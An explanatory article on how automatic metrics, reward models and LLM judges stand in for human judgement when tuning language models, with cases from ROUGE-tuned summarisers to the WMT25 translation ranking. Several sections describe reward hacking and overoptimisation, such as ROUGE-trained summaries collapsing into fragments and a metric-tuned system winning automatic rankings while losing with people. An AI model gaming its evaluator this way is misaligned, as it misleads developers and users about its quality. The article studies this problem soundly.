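# Automatic Evaluation in Place of Human Judgement for Tuning Language Models

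## Why generated text needs human approval, and how a score can stand in for it

Automatic evaluation uses a formula or program, rather than a human reader, to score machine-written text. Developers use these scores to measure and improve the output of language models, the systems behind chat assistants, machine translation and automatic summaries. The earliest widely used scores counted the words that a text shared with a human-written example. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used one language model to grade the output of another. Both kinds of score stand in for a reader's opinion, and their usefulness depends on how closely they match it.

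Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge stock of existing text. The model learns to continue text plausibly, but nothing in this training rewards it for helping a reader, so developers also need people's opinions of what it writes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Size alone did not close this gap. The people they hired to compare answers preferred those of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

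Readers judge the text a company shows them by their own standards, so someone has to check whether it meets those standards. The direct way is to ask people, but this is slow. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid US$140 for one English teacher to rate 200 short stories, and the process took over a week from recruitment to results. A team that changes its system every day cannot wait a week for each evaluation, which is why Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, regard cheap automatic scores as necessary for development. If a score agrees closely enough with people's judgement, a developer can ask people about a sample and use the score for the rest. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a score learned from their rankings then guided training on 31,000 prompts that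 had no human labels.

### Acceptable text and valuable text

Readers' approval covers two standards. Text is *acceptable* if it meets the minimum requirements for showing it to readers, such as being accurate and inoffensive. Text is *valuable* if it leaves readers better off than they would be without it.

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, made a similar distinction in *Accuracy, Fluency, and Utility* (2019). He separated how well a text reads, whether everything in it is true to the data, and whether it helps the reader do something. He also described two trivial programs that each do well on only one of these. The first takes an old report of a sports match and swaps in new names and scores, which produces fluent and plausible but false text. The second prints ten correct facts from the match data through a fixed template, which is close to useless to a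 fan who wants to know how the match was won. Language models can have the same problem. When Ouyang and colleagues told their tuned models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the models leaned towards truthful but uninformative answers.

The minimum acceptable quality depends on how the text will be used. A doctor cannot work from a patient summary that contains errors, and Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2022) cite an industry panel's warning that even rare mistakes can make users lose trust in a system. Value is harder to establish because it depends on what readers do after reading the text. Reiter prefers evidence that readers made better decisions or changed their behaviour, and in 2019 he knew of no automatic metric that reliably measured usefulness.

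Most tuning relies on *preference*, which is easier to collect. Preference here means which text a person picks or rates higher when asked, but people can pick a text that does them no good. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out a further gap in their own data, since the labellers had not written the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted.

### Four kinds of automatic evaluator

The oldest kind of score measures overlap with a *reference*, a text that a person has written for the same task. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) notes that writing references is expensive and, for open conversation, not even straightforward. Closeness to the reference also stops measuring quality when a system writes better than the person who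 supplied the reference, which language models now sometimes do, according to *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026).

A trained metric uses a neural network instead of counting shared words. Developers train the network to predict human ratings of earlier outputs. COMET and MetricX are trained metrics for translation. Such a metric can score a good paraphrase highly even when it shares few words with the reference, but it has learned only from the kinds of text and error that its raters saw.

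A *reward model* also learns from people, usually from comparisons, and its main purpose is to serve as a target in tuning. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to one prompt and had them rank the set. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

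Here r is the score, log is the natural logarithm, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73 that a person would prefer the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push the scores towards the right order. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A high reward therefore means only that people would probably prefer this answer to another, and the answer may still be unfit to show anyone.

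The newest kind is the *model judge*, a general-purpose language model prompted to score a text, compare two texts, or pass or fail one. The prompt often includes a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A judge needs no references and no training data of its own, so a developer can set one up in an afternoon. Schmidtová and colleagues searched 24,291 research papers on text generation and found 19 that used model judges in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Of the papers with a judge, 38.6% reported no human evaluation. Reiter wrote in 2026 that judges seem to work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers never check whether a judge works in their own case.

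### What developers do with a score

The most modest use of a score is to compare systems. A developer scores a batch of outputs from each of two versions and ships the better one. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted by Willison (2025), proposed testing the evaluation itself: if a skilled human judge finds version A much better than B, the evaluation should score A much higher, and where the judge and the evaluation disagree, the evaluation needs fixing. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model's scores to make several such choices, including which version of a trained model to keep and which of two researchers, after an hour's search each, had found the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts.

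Using scores to choose among outputs puts more pressure on the evaluator. In *best-of-n*, the system writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. The winner among a hundred answers may have scored highest because it is good or because the evaluator made an error, and each additional answer is another chance for such an error.

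A developer can also have the system revise its text. A language model receives the score, or a judge's written criticism, and rewrites the text, and the loop repeats until the score stops rising. The result can be very different from anything the system would have written at the first attempt.

Training goes furthest, because it changes the model's behaviour on every future prompt. In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Repeated over many thousands of answers, this will find whatever earns reward, including things that no labeller would have approved. The standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises, on average over prompts x and answers y,

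r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take an answer with a reward of 2.0 that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer is worth 1.7. An answer that the starting model would hardly ever have written must earn a great deal of reward to pay for itself.

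Ouyang and colleagues added this term to limit *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the score keeps rising but people judge the text to be getting worse. The penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

This ranking of the four uses is rough, because picking the best of a thousand answers can optimize more strongly against an evaluator than a few training steps with a large β.

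### Checking the evaluator against people

The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the evaluator and a person reach the same verdict. It flatters the evaluator when one verdict is common. If a person and a judge each pass 90% of texts at random, they will agree 82% of the time without either having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

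with p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the example, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) applied this correction for chance agreement to 21 model judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with expert verdicts, agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of the drop. The percentage leaves out every pair that the human expert called a tie, and with two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. A high percentage can therefore mislead both because some verdicts are common and because it leaves out hard cases. A good result on one test also does not necessarily carry over to another. Llama 3.3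 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers.

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure is correlation, and the result can be very different for single texts than for averages over whole systems, as Chiang and Lee's experiment shows. They gave three English teachers and four language models the same instructions and the same 400 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an early and weak model. Each rated the stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. The two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human stories higher on all four qualities, as the teachers did. The other two models showed no clear preference.

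Text-davinci-003 and the teachers agreed much less on individual stories. Chiang and Lee measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of story pairs that two raters order the same way minus the share they order differently, and found values from 0.12 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means the raters order 56% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The model also gave the two groups of stories more similar average scores for enjoyment. The teachers gave human stories 3.78 and GPT-2's stories 2.59, while text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and 3.84, which is the same order but about an eighth of the gap. Human stories are easy to tell from GPT-2's, and a judge that compresses differences this much could well miss the gap between two good systems.

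A developer needs only average scores to compare systems, but best-of-n, revision and training all depend on the score of each individual text, where evaluators agree less with human judges. Evidence that an evaluator ranks systems correctly is therefore a poor reason to train on its scores.

People also disagree with one another. On enjoyment, all three teachers gave the same rating to 9.5% of the human stories and 3.5% of GPT-2's. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other in 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. By that measure, a reward model predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have. Reiter warns that crowdworkers, the online workers who do much of this rating, may hand the task to a chatbot, which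 would add noise. Averaging over many raters cancels random disagreement but not the tastes or blind spots they share, and an evaluator trained on their ratings will learn those too.

### Which human judgement a score can replace

Chiang and Lee made the early case for replacing human raters with models, arguing that models are cheaper, faster and easier to repeat. The best model rated their stories in a few hours for under US$5. Another researcher can rerun that model with the same settings, but could hardly do the same with the three teachers who had rated the stories. Chiang and Lee still recommended using models for quick judgements during development and people before release.

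Reiter accepts part of this in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* (2024), where he wrote that models can replace most of the ratings that researchers collect from crowdworkers and students. He considers many of these ratings badly designed, and none come from the system's real users. He thought models could only partly replace experts who read closely and mark each error. He saw no substitute for testing impact, meaning what happens when people use a system for real. One of his own systems wrote letters to help smokers quit, and it took a randomised trial to show that the letters did not work.

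Reiter (2021) argued that text metrics are surrogate endpoints, like those used in medicine. Doctors sometimes measure a surrogate such as viral load because mortality takes too long to observe, but they rely on it only where it correlates highly with the outcome that matters. Researchers, he argued, use text metrics even where the correlation is limited. His 2026 survey describes a study of health queries that shows what a surrogate can miss. Language models did well when they received the patient's scenario directly or talked to a simulated patient, but much worse with human users, who often described their situation in a confused way.

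The dispute is thus mainly about which people a score can replace, and for which tasks. It is also about cost. Huidrom and Belz, in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, point out that nobody knows whether an LLM judge is reliable until they have compared it with human evaluation, which brings back the cost the judge was supposed to save. Developers could spread that cost over thousands of later uses, but only if the result of the comparison stays valid. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that it does not, because systems adapt to the judge, so each development cycle needs fresh human judgements. Whether a score can stand in for people therefore depends on whether it agrees with them on ordinary text, and whether it still does once developers have tuned a system to raise it.

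## Summaries tuned to match reference texts

Developers of translation and summarisation software met both problems long before chat assistants. From 2002 they scored output by its overlap with reference texts, and from 2003 they tuned whole systems to raise those scores. The experiments in this section date from 2003 to 2022 and used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so their exact figures may not hold for newer systems.

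Researchers turned to automatic scoring of summaries because human evaluation took so much labour. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple human evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a large comparison of summarisers sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, would take more than 3,000 hours of work.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures precision: how much of the machine's text also occurs in the reference. The unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, and the usual version takes n from 1 to 4. For each n, a program counts the n-grams in the translation that match the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions:

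BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, equal to e^(1 − r/c) when the translation's length c is shorter than the reference's length r, and to 1 otherwise. A translation half as long as its reference keeps 37% of its score. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE originally measured recall, or how much of the reference reappears in the machine's text. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. Later papers often report F1, which combines recall with precision.

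Suppose the reference summary is "The court rejected the appeal on Friday", and two systems produce the summaries below.

| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court allowed the appeal on Friday | No | 6/7 = 0.86 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Judges turned down the challenge on Friday | Yes | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |

The first summary, which is false, contains every word of the reference except "rejected", so it matches six words out of seven. The second, which is true, shares only "the", "on" and "Friday". All three sentences have seven words, so each summary's ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are equal, and the false summary scores twice as high as the true one. The true summary's BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word phrase with the reference and BLEU multiplies the precisions for each phrase length. For this reason, developers normally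 compute BLEU over a whole test set.

Lin knew that matching pairs of words could miss the meaning. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Lin's remedy was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It scores the first sentence 0.75 and the second 0.5. ROUGE-L helps when words change places, but not in the court example, where the false summary still scores 0.86.

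Lin validated ROUGE by correlating systems' average ROUGE scores with human scores from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003. The judges had rated how much of the content of one human-written summary each machine summary covered. ROUGE was therefore meant from the start to match judgements of coverage, and a summary could score well while being badly written or adding false statements.

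### From measurement to target

Translation systems of the early 2000s built many candidate translations of a sentence from short phrases and ranked them by a weighted sum of features, such as how natural the English word order was and how well each phrase matched the original. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights so that the top-ranked candidates scored as well as possible on the automatic evaluation metric.

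Ordinary training methods follow a slope, but BLEU doesn't provide one, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the same candidate on top. BLEU therefore stays flat and then jumps, and minimum error rate training looks for the jumps. Suppose candidate A scores 2 + w and candidate B scores 1 + 3w, where w is the weight to be set. A ranks higher when w is below 0.5 and B ranks higher when w is above it, so if B has the better BLEU score, w should be above 0.5. The procedure finds all such crossing points for a set of sentences, computes BLEU in each interval between them and keeps the interval with the best score. It then repeats the search in other directions, with new candidates.

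Och expected that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. By then, other metrics had matched human ratings more closely than BLEU in earlier studies. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and METEOR gives credit for synonyms. Cer and colleagues tuned the same translation system separately on each metric and asked online workers in the United States to compare the results on 200 sentences per language.

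Tuning on other metrics did not produce better translations than tuning on BLEU. For Chinese, people preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned on TERp, an extension of TER, in 57.5% of comparisons. For Arabic, they preferred it in 62% of comparisons to a system tuned on a version of METEOR whose settings came from human rankings. Most other pairs of systems were too close to rank using 200 sentences. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and its close relative NIST were still the best general choice for tuning, and that tuning on a metric that correlates better with human judgement does not necessarily produce better translations.

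METEOR's treatment of length may explain part of the Arabic result. Its standard settings put far more weight on recall than on precision, which favours long translations. That may matter little when the metric scores systems built for other purposes, but tuning a system on it encourages longer output. When Cer and colleagues weighted recall and precision equally, the METEOR-tuned system came out almost level with the BLEU-tuned one. Their systems also had only 14 or 16 adjustable weights, compared with millions of parameters in the neural networks that followed, so tuning had little room to produce strange text.

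### Reinforcement learning on the metric

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the network that Google built to replace its phrase-based translator. The researchers first trained it to predict the words of human translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning until its BLEU score stopped rising. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. In the court example, the true summary now gets some credit, 4/22 or 0.18, but the false one gets 13/22, or 0.59.

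On English-to-French translation, refinement raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, a record at the time. Bilingual raters then scored 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). The average was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after.

| English to French system | BLEU | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before refinement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
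| Neural, after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and human judgements of quality. In the table, moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 on the human scale. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the human score, but it fell by 0.02. A sample of 500 sentences could miss an improvement of 0.14, so the experiment does not prove that refinement was useless. Still, the result led Google's researchers to leave the step out of their experiments on the company's production data.

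Summarisation produced a much clearer result a year later. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network at Salesforce on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model wrote two summaries of each article, one by always choosing the most likely next word and one by choosing words with some randomness. Training made the random summary more probable if its ROUGE-L score was higher than the other summary's, and less probable if it was lower.

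The study compared three models. The first learned only to predict the words of the reference summaries. The second started from the first and then trained on ROUGE alone, and the third trained on both goals together. For each of 100 articles, five online workers rated each model's summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training goal | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
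|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reference | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores was the worst by both human measures. Its summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and single words between full stops. That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the readable alternatives scored 41.58 and 44.00. ROUGE does not reward complete sentences, so tuning for it did not train the model to write them. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

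Training the model both to raise its ROUGE score and to predict human sentences improved on the first model in ROUGE and human ratings, presumably because predicting human sentences kept its grammar intact. Readers could easily miss how much combining the two goals mattered, because the abstract reports the ROUGE score of 41.16 and the favourable human ratings in consecutive sentences, although the score belongs to the ROUGE-only model and the ratings to the mixed one. The human evaluation also did not score accuracy separately. The mixed model's sample summary refers to "the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article describes one race there.

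### A reward learned from comparisons

If word overlap is a poor target, developers can try to learn a better one from people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two years before InstructGPT used the same method for general instructions. They used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limits the effect of length on people's choices.

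Hired labellers read a post and two summaries, then chose the summary that would more faithfully convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. In an earlier project, labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

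The project collected 64,832 comparisons, trained reward models on them and used the reward models to tune summarisers by reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the Reddit authors' summaries.

A tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Its summaries tended to be longer, which accounted for about a third of its lead over an imitating model of the same size. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the imitating model's summaries.

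Reiter's warning about references applies here, since people usually preferred the machine's summary to the reference. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary in the CNN and Daily Mail collection, which Paulus and colleagues had used.

ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell accordingly, from about 57% on pairs of summaries from the imitating models to about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the tuned model. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the tuned model's pairs. They also responded to changes in meaning that word counts miss. When the researchers altered reference summaries so that the people in them swapped roles, as in Lin's example of the police and the gunman, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

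Stiennon and colleagues then compared ROUGE and reward models as optimization targets. For each, they used best-of-n sampling, selecting the highest-scoring of n summaries, and asked people to compare it with the reference. As n grew, the summaries selected using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than those selected using any of the reward models.

The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Under strong enough tuning, an earlier version of the model ended up giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The project's own labellers judged the final summaries, and they had been trained to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, so the preference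 rates measure success by that standard rather than by what Reddit's readers would want.

The method also required thousands of hours of labellers' time for the comparisons and about 320 GPU-days to tune the larger model. Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to put the same effort into collecting better human-written summaries to imitate, so it remained unclear how much of the gain came from learning from comparisons and how much from careful human work.

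### Metrics that resemble one another

Reporting several metrics was an easier way for researchers to address the weaknesses of any one, but it helps only if the metrics make different mistakes. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested this on nine datasets of translations, summaries, dialogue and image descriptions, with more than 270,000 scores. For each text, they ranked the competing systems by every metric and by every human criterion, such as readability or faithfulness to the content. They measured the share of system pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, which is 0 for identical rankings and would be about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

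On average, two human criteria ranked 16% of system pairs differently, two automatic metrics 20%, and a human criterion and a metric 35%. The metrics included BERTScore and MoverScore, which use a neural network to compare the meanings of words, but they ranked systems much as BLEU and ROUGE did. A statistical model that predicted human ratings from all the metrics together rarely reached a correlation above 0.4.

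Five overlap scores that all favour the same system are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The agreement among human criteria is harder to interpret. Colombo and colleagues suggest that good systems tend to be good in every respect, but raters who like a text may also score it higher on every criterion, which would produce the same pattern. Colombo and colleagues also ranked systems one text at a time, whereas developers usually average a metric over a whole test set, which partly cancels random errors.

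### The defence of overlap metrics

Supporters of BLEU never claimed that it could compare any two texts. In the lecture *Statistical Machine Translation*, the translation researcher Philipp Koehn (2007) showed a case where it failed badly. Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules, had the lowest BLEU score of three systems but high human ratings for fluency and accuracy. Koehn still considered automatic metrics "too useful to be abandoned". He argued that a better BLEU score still indicated a better system during development, and that people should make the final assessment.

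This is a reasonable position when a developer compares two versions of one system. Both versions tend to phrase things in similar ways, so any unfair penalty for wording falls on both and largely cancels out. That would not happen with Systran, because its wording was different from the start. Another advantage is that once someone has written the references, a developer can score thousands of outputs in seconds, as often as needed, and the same text always gets the same score.

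Google's experiment shows a limit of this defence. It also compared two versions of one system, but the second scored higher because it was trained on a metric closely related to BLEU. A rise in BLEU is better evidence when the improvement comes from another source, such as more training data or a better network, and the developer uses the metric only to check the result. Even then, the fall in ROUGE's agreement from 57% to 50% suggests that the check becomes less reliable as systems' output becomes better than the reference texts.

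Overlap metrics were still in use in 2025 and 2026, mostly alongside other evaluators. Galileo's *ROUGE Metric*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, describes ROUGE as still the most widely reported score for summaries. It advises developers to pair ROUGE with a metric that compares meaning and with a model judge whose verdicts they have validated. ROUGE works best in this combination as a cheap first check. A sudden drop in the score after a software change can reveal that summaries are empty, cut short or in the wrong language before a developer pays for a judge or a human reader.

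## The translation system that won on metrics and lost with people

Translation researchers built trained metrics to correct the faults of word-counting metrics such as BLEU. By 2025 developers were using the trained metrics as they had once used BLEU, to select translations and to train systems. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) is a large test of how well this works. Each year its organisers collect new texts, gather translations from many systems and rank the results.

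*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports different winners under automatic and human evaluation. The task covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers added, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system from the Chinese company Tencent, had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair. When people rated the translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs they assessed, and Shy-hunyuan-MT finished considerably lower.

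### How a trained metric scores a translation

COMET is a family of trained metrics. The standard version takes the source text, the translation and a reference. A neural network already trained on many languages turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a final layer combines the lists into a single score. XCOMET is a newer, larger version. CometKiwi scores translations without a reference, which researchers call *quality estimation*. MetricX, from Google, predicts how much error a translation contains, so a lower number is better. WMT prints MetricX scores with a minus sign so that higher is better for every metric.

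All of these metrics were trained on people's ratings of translations from existing systems. They may be much less accurate on translations optimized for high metric scores.

### Five scores in one ranking

The organisers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most language pairs. Three came from trained metrics: XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi. The other two came from model judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which rated each translation without seeing a reference. For each metric, the organisers averaged a system's scores over the test set and rescaled the average:

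z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile)

Here x is the system's average, and the median, best score and 25th percentile are taken over all systems. This scaling stops one very bad system from making the differences between good ones look small. The organisers then averaged the five z values with equal weight and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. AutoRank therefore shows how far apart the systems are as well as their order. Gemini's AutoRank of 3.4 for English to Czech was the second-best result, some way behind the first.

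The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which translations people would evaluate. They could afford human evaluation of about 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight best "constrained" systems, which had to be open and have at most 20 billion parameters, and filled the remaining places in AutoRank order. For every other system, the automatic rank became the official result. A good system that scored badly on the metrics could therefore miss the human evaluation. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation.

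### What people marked and how they scored it

For most language pairs, the organisers used Error Span Annotation. A bilingual annotator reads the translation beside the source, highlights each error and labels it minor or major, then scores the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the score more reliable. The annotators were professional translators or linguists for some languages and paid members of a selected online crowd for others. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also sorted errors by type, and a formula turned their marks into a score.

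The table shows two language pairs. The individual metric scores come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), and the last two columns come from the later findings.

| Translation from English | CometKiwi | MetricX | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | AutoRank (1 is best) | People (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
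| Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.5 | 0.639 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 87.1 |
| Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | −6.2 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic: GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | −7.8 | 0.265 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 6.7 | 77.0 |

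In both languages, all three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini. Both judges scored Gemini higher, though Command A did so by only 0.1 in Czech, and people also rated Gemini higher. Each metric and judge had equal weight, so the three trained metrics decided the result.

For Arabic, Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian dialect. Annotators apparently treated this as a failure of the whole translation, since they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100. CometKiwi has no input for the target language, so it could not check for the dialect. The prompt for the LLM judges did name the language, yet GPT-4.1, as a judge, scored Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations only about nine points below its own.

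Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT did much better in the human evaluation of other language pairs. It was within about two points of Gemini in Czech, Ukrainian, Serbian and Italian, and above it in Chinese. It was the best constrained system in 10 language pairs, with only 7 billion parameters. Its weak results included Icelandic, where it trailed Gemini by 14 points, and Japanese, where annotators placed it between eighth and twelfth. It was a good small system, as the metrics indicated, but they overrated it by ranking it above the best large systems in almost every language pair.

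### What Tencent had trained the system to do

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain how they built the system. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on translated texts, then tuned it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 0.2 · BLEU + 0.4 · XCOMET + 0.4 · DeepSeek

The last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model acting as judge. The model writes several translations of the same text, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group:

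advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Translations with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose four translations receive rewards of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82. Their mean is 0.76 and standard deviation about 0.045, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If the rewards were ten times closer together, the advantages would be the same. A difference in score too small for any reader to notice can therefore affect training as much as a large one. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, limits this effect.

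The system then generated five candidate translations of each text, and a second model learned to select from them or combine them into a final version. Tencent trained that model on the same reward, so the metrics influenced both the candidates and the final version.

This reward closely resembled the ranking. Both used XCOMET, although in different sizes. The DeepSeek judge used prompts adapted from GEMBA, as Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes for a closely related model. The organisers gave prompts from the same family to GPT-4.1 and Command A. Tencent also used CometKiwi to filter the related model's training data.

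Kocmi and colleagues wrote that the discrepancy "may be due to" the use of XCOMET and a GEMBA-style judge in training. Later in the paper, they stated more firmly that tuning on metrics gave some systems artificially high automatic scores. Their evidence is that the reward resembled the metrics used for the ranking, and that other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection, also fell when people rated them. This evidence makes the explanation likely but doesn't prove it. To test it, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the metric rewards and ask people to compare the results. Zheng and colleagues present no such comparison, and their results section contains only automatic scores. They also claim a perfect AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 directions, but their table gives 11.5 for English to Bhojpuri.

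When the organisers released the preliminary ranking in August 2025, they had warned that the scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose among translations, and that human results would replace those scores. Tencent nevertheless announced first place in 30 of 31 language pairs in its technical report in September, and The Decoder repeated the claim to a wider public in *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models*.

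### Choosing the candidate closest to the others

Many WMT25 teams used metrics without training on them. The simplest method is best-of-n with a quality-estimation metric such as CometKiwi. Metrics that need a reference present a difficulty, because a system translating a new text has none. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* gets round this by treating the other candidates as references. It computes

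average score of y = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ u(y, y′)

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 candidates y′, and u(y, y′) is the metric's score for y with y′ as the reference. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average. The idea is that a translation resembling many other plausible translations is unlikely to contain a freak error.

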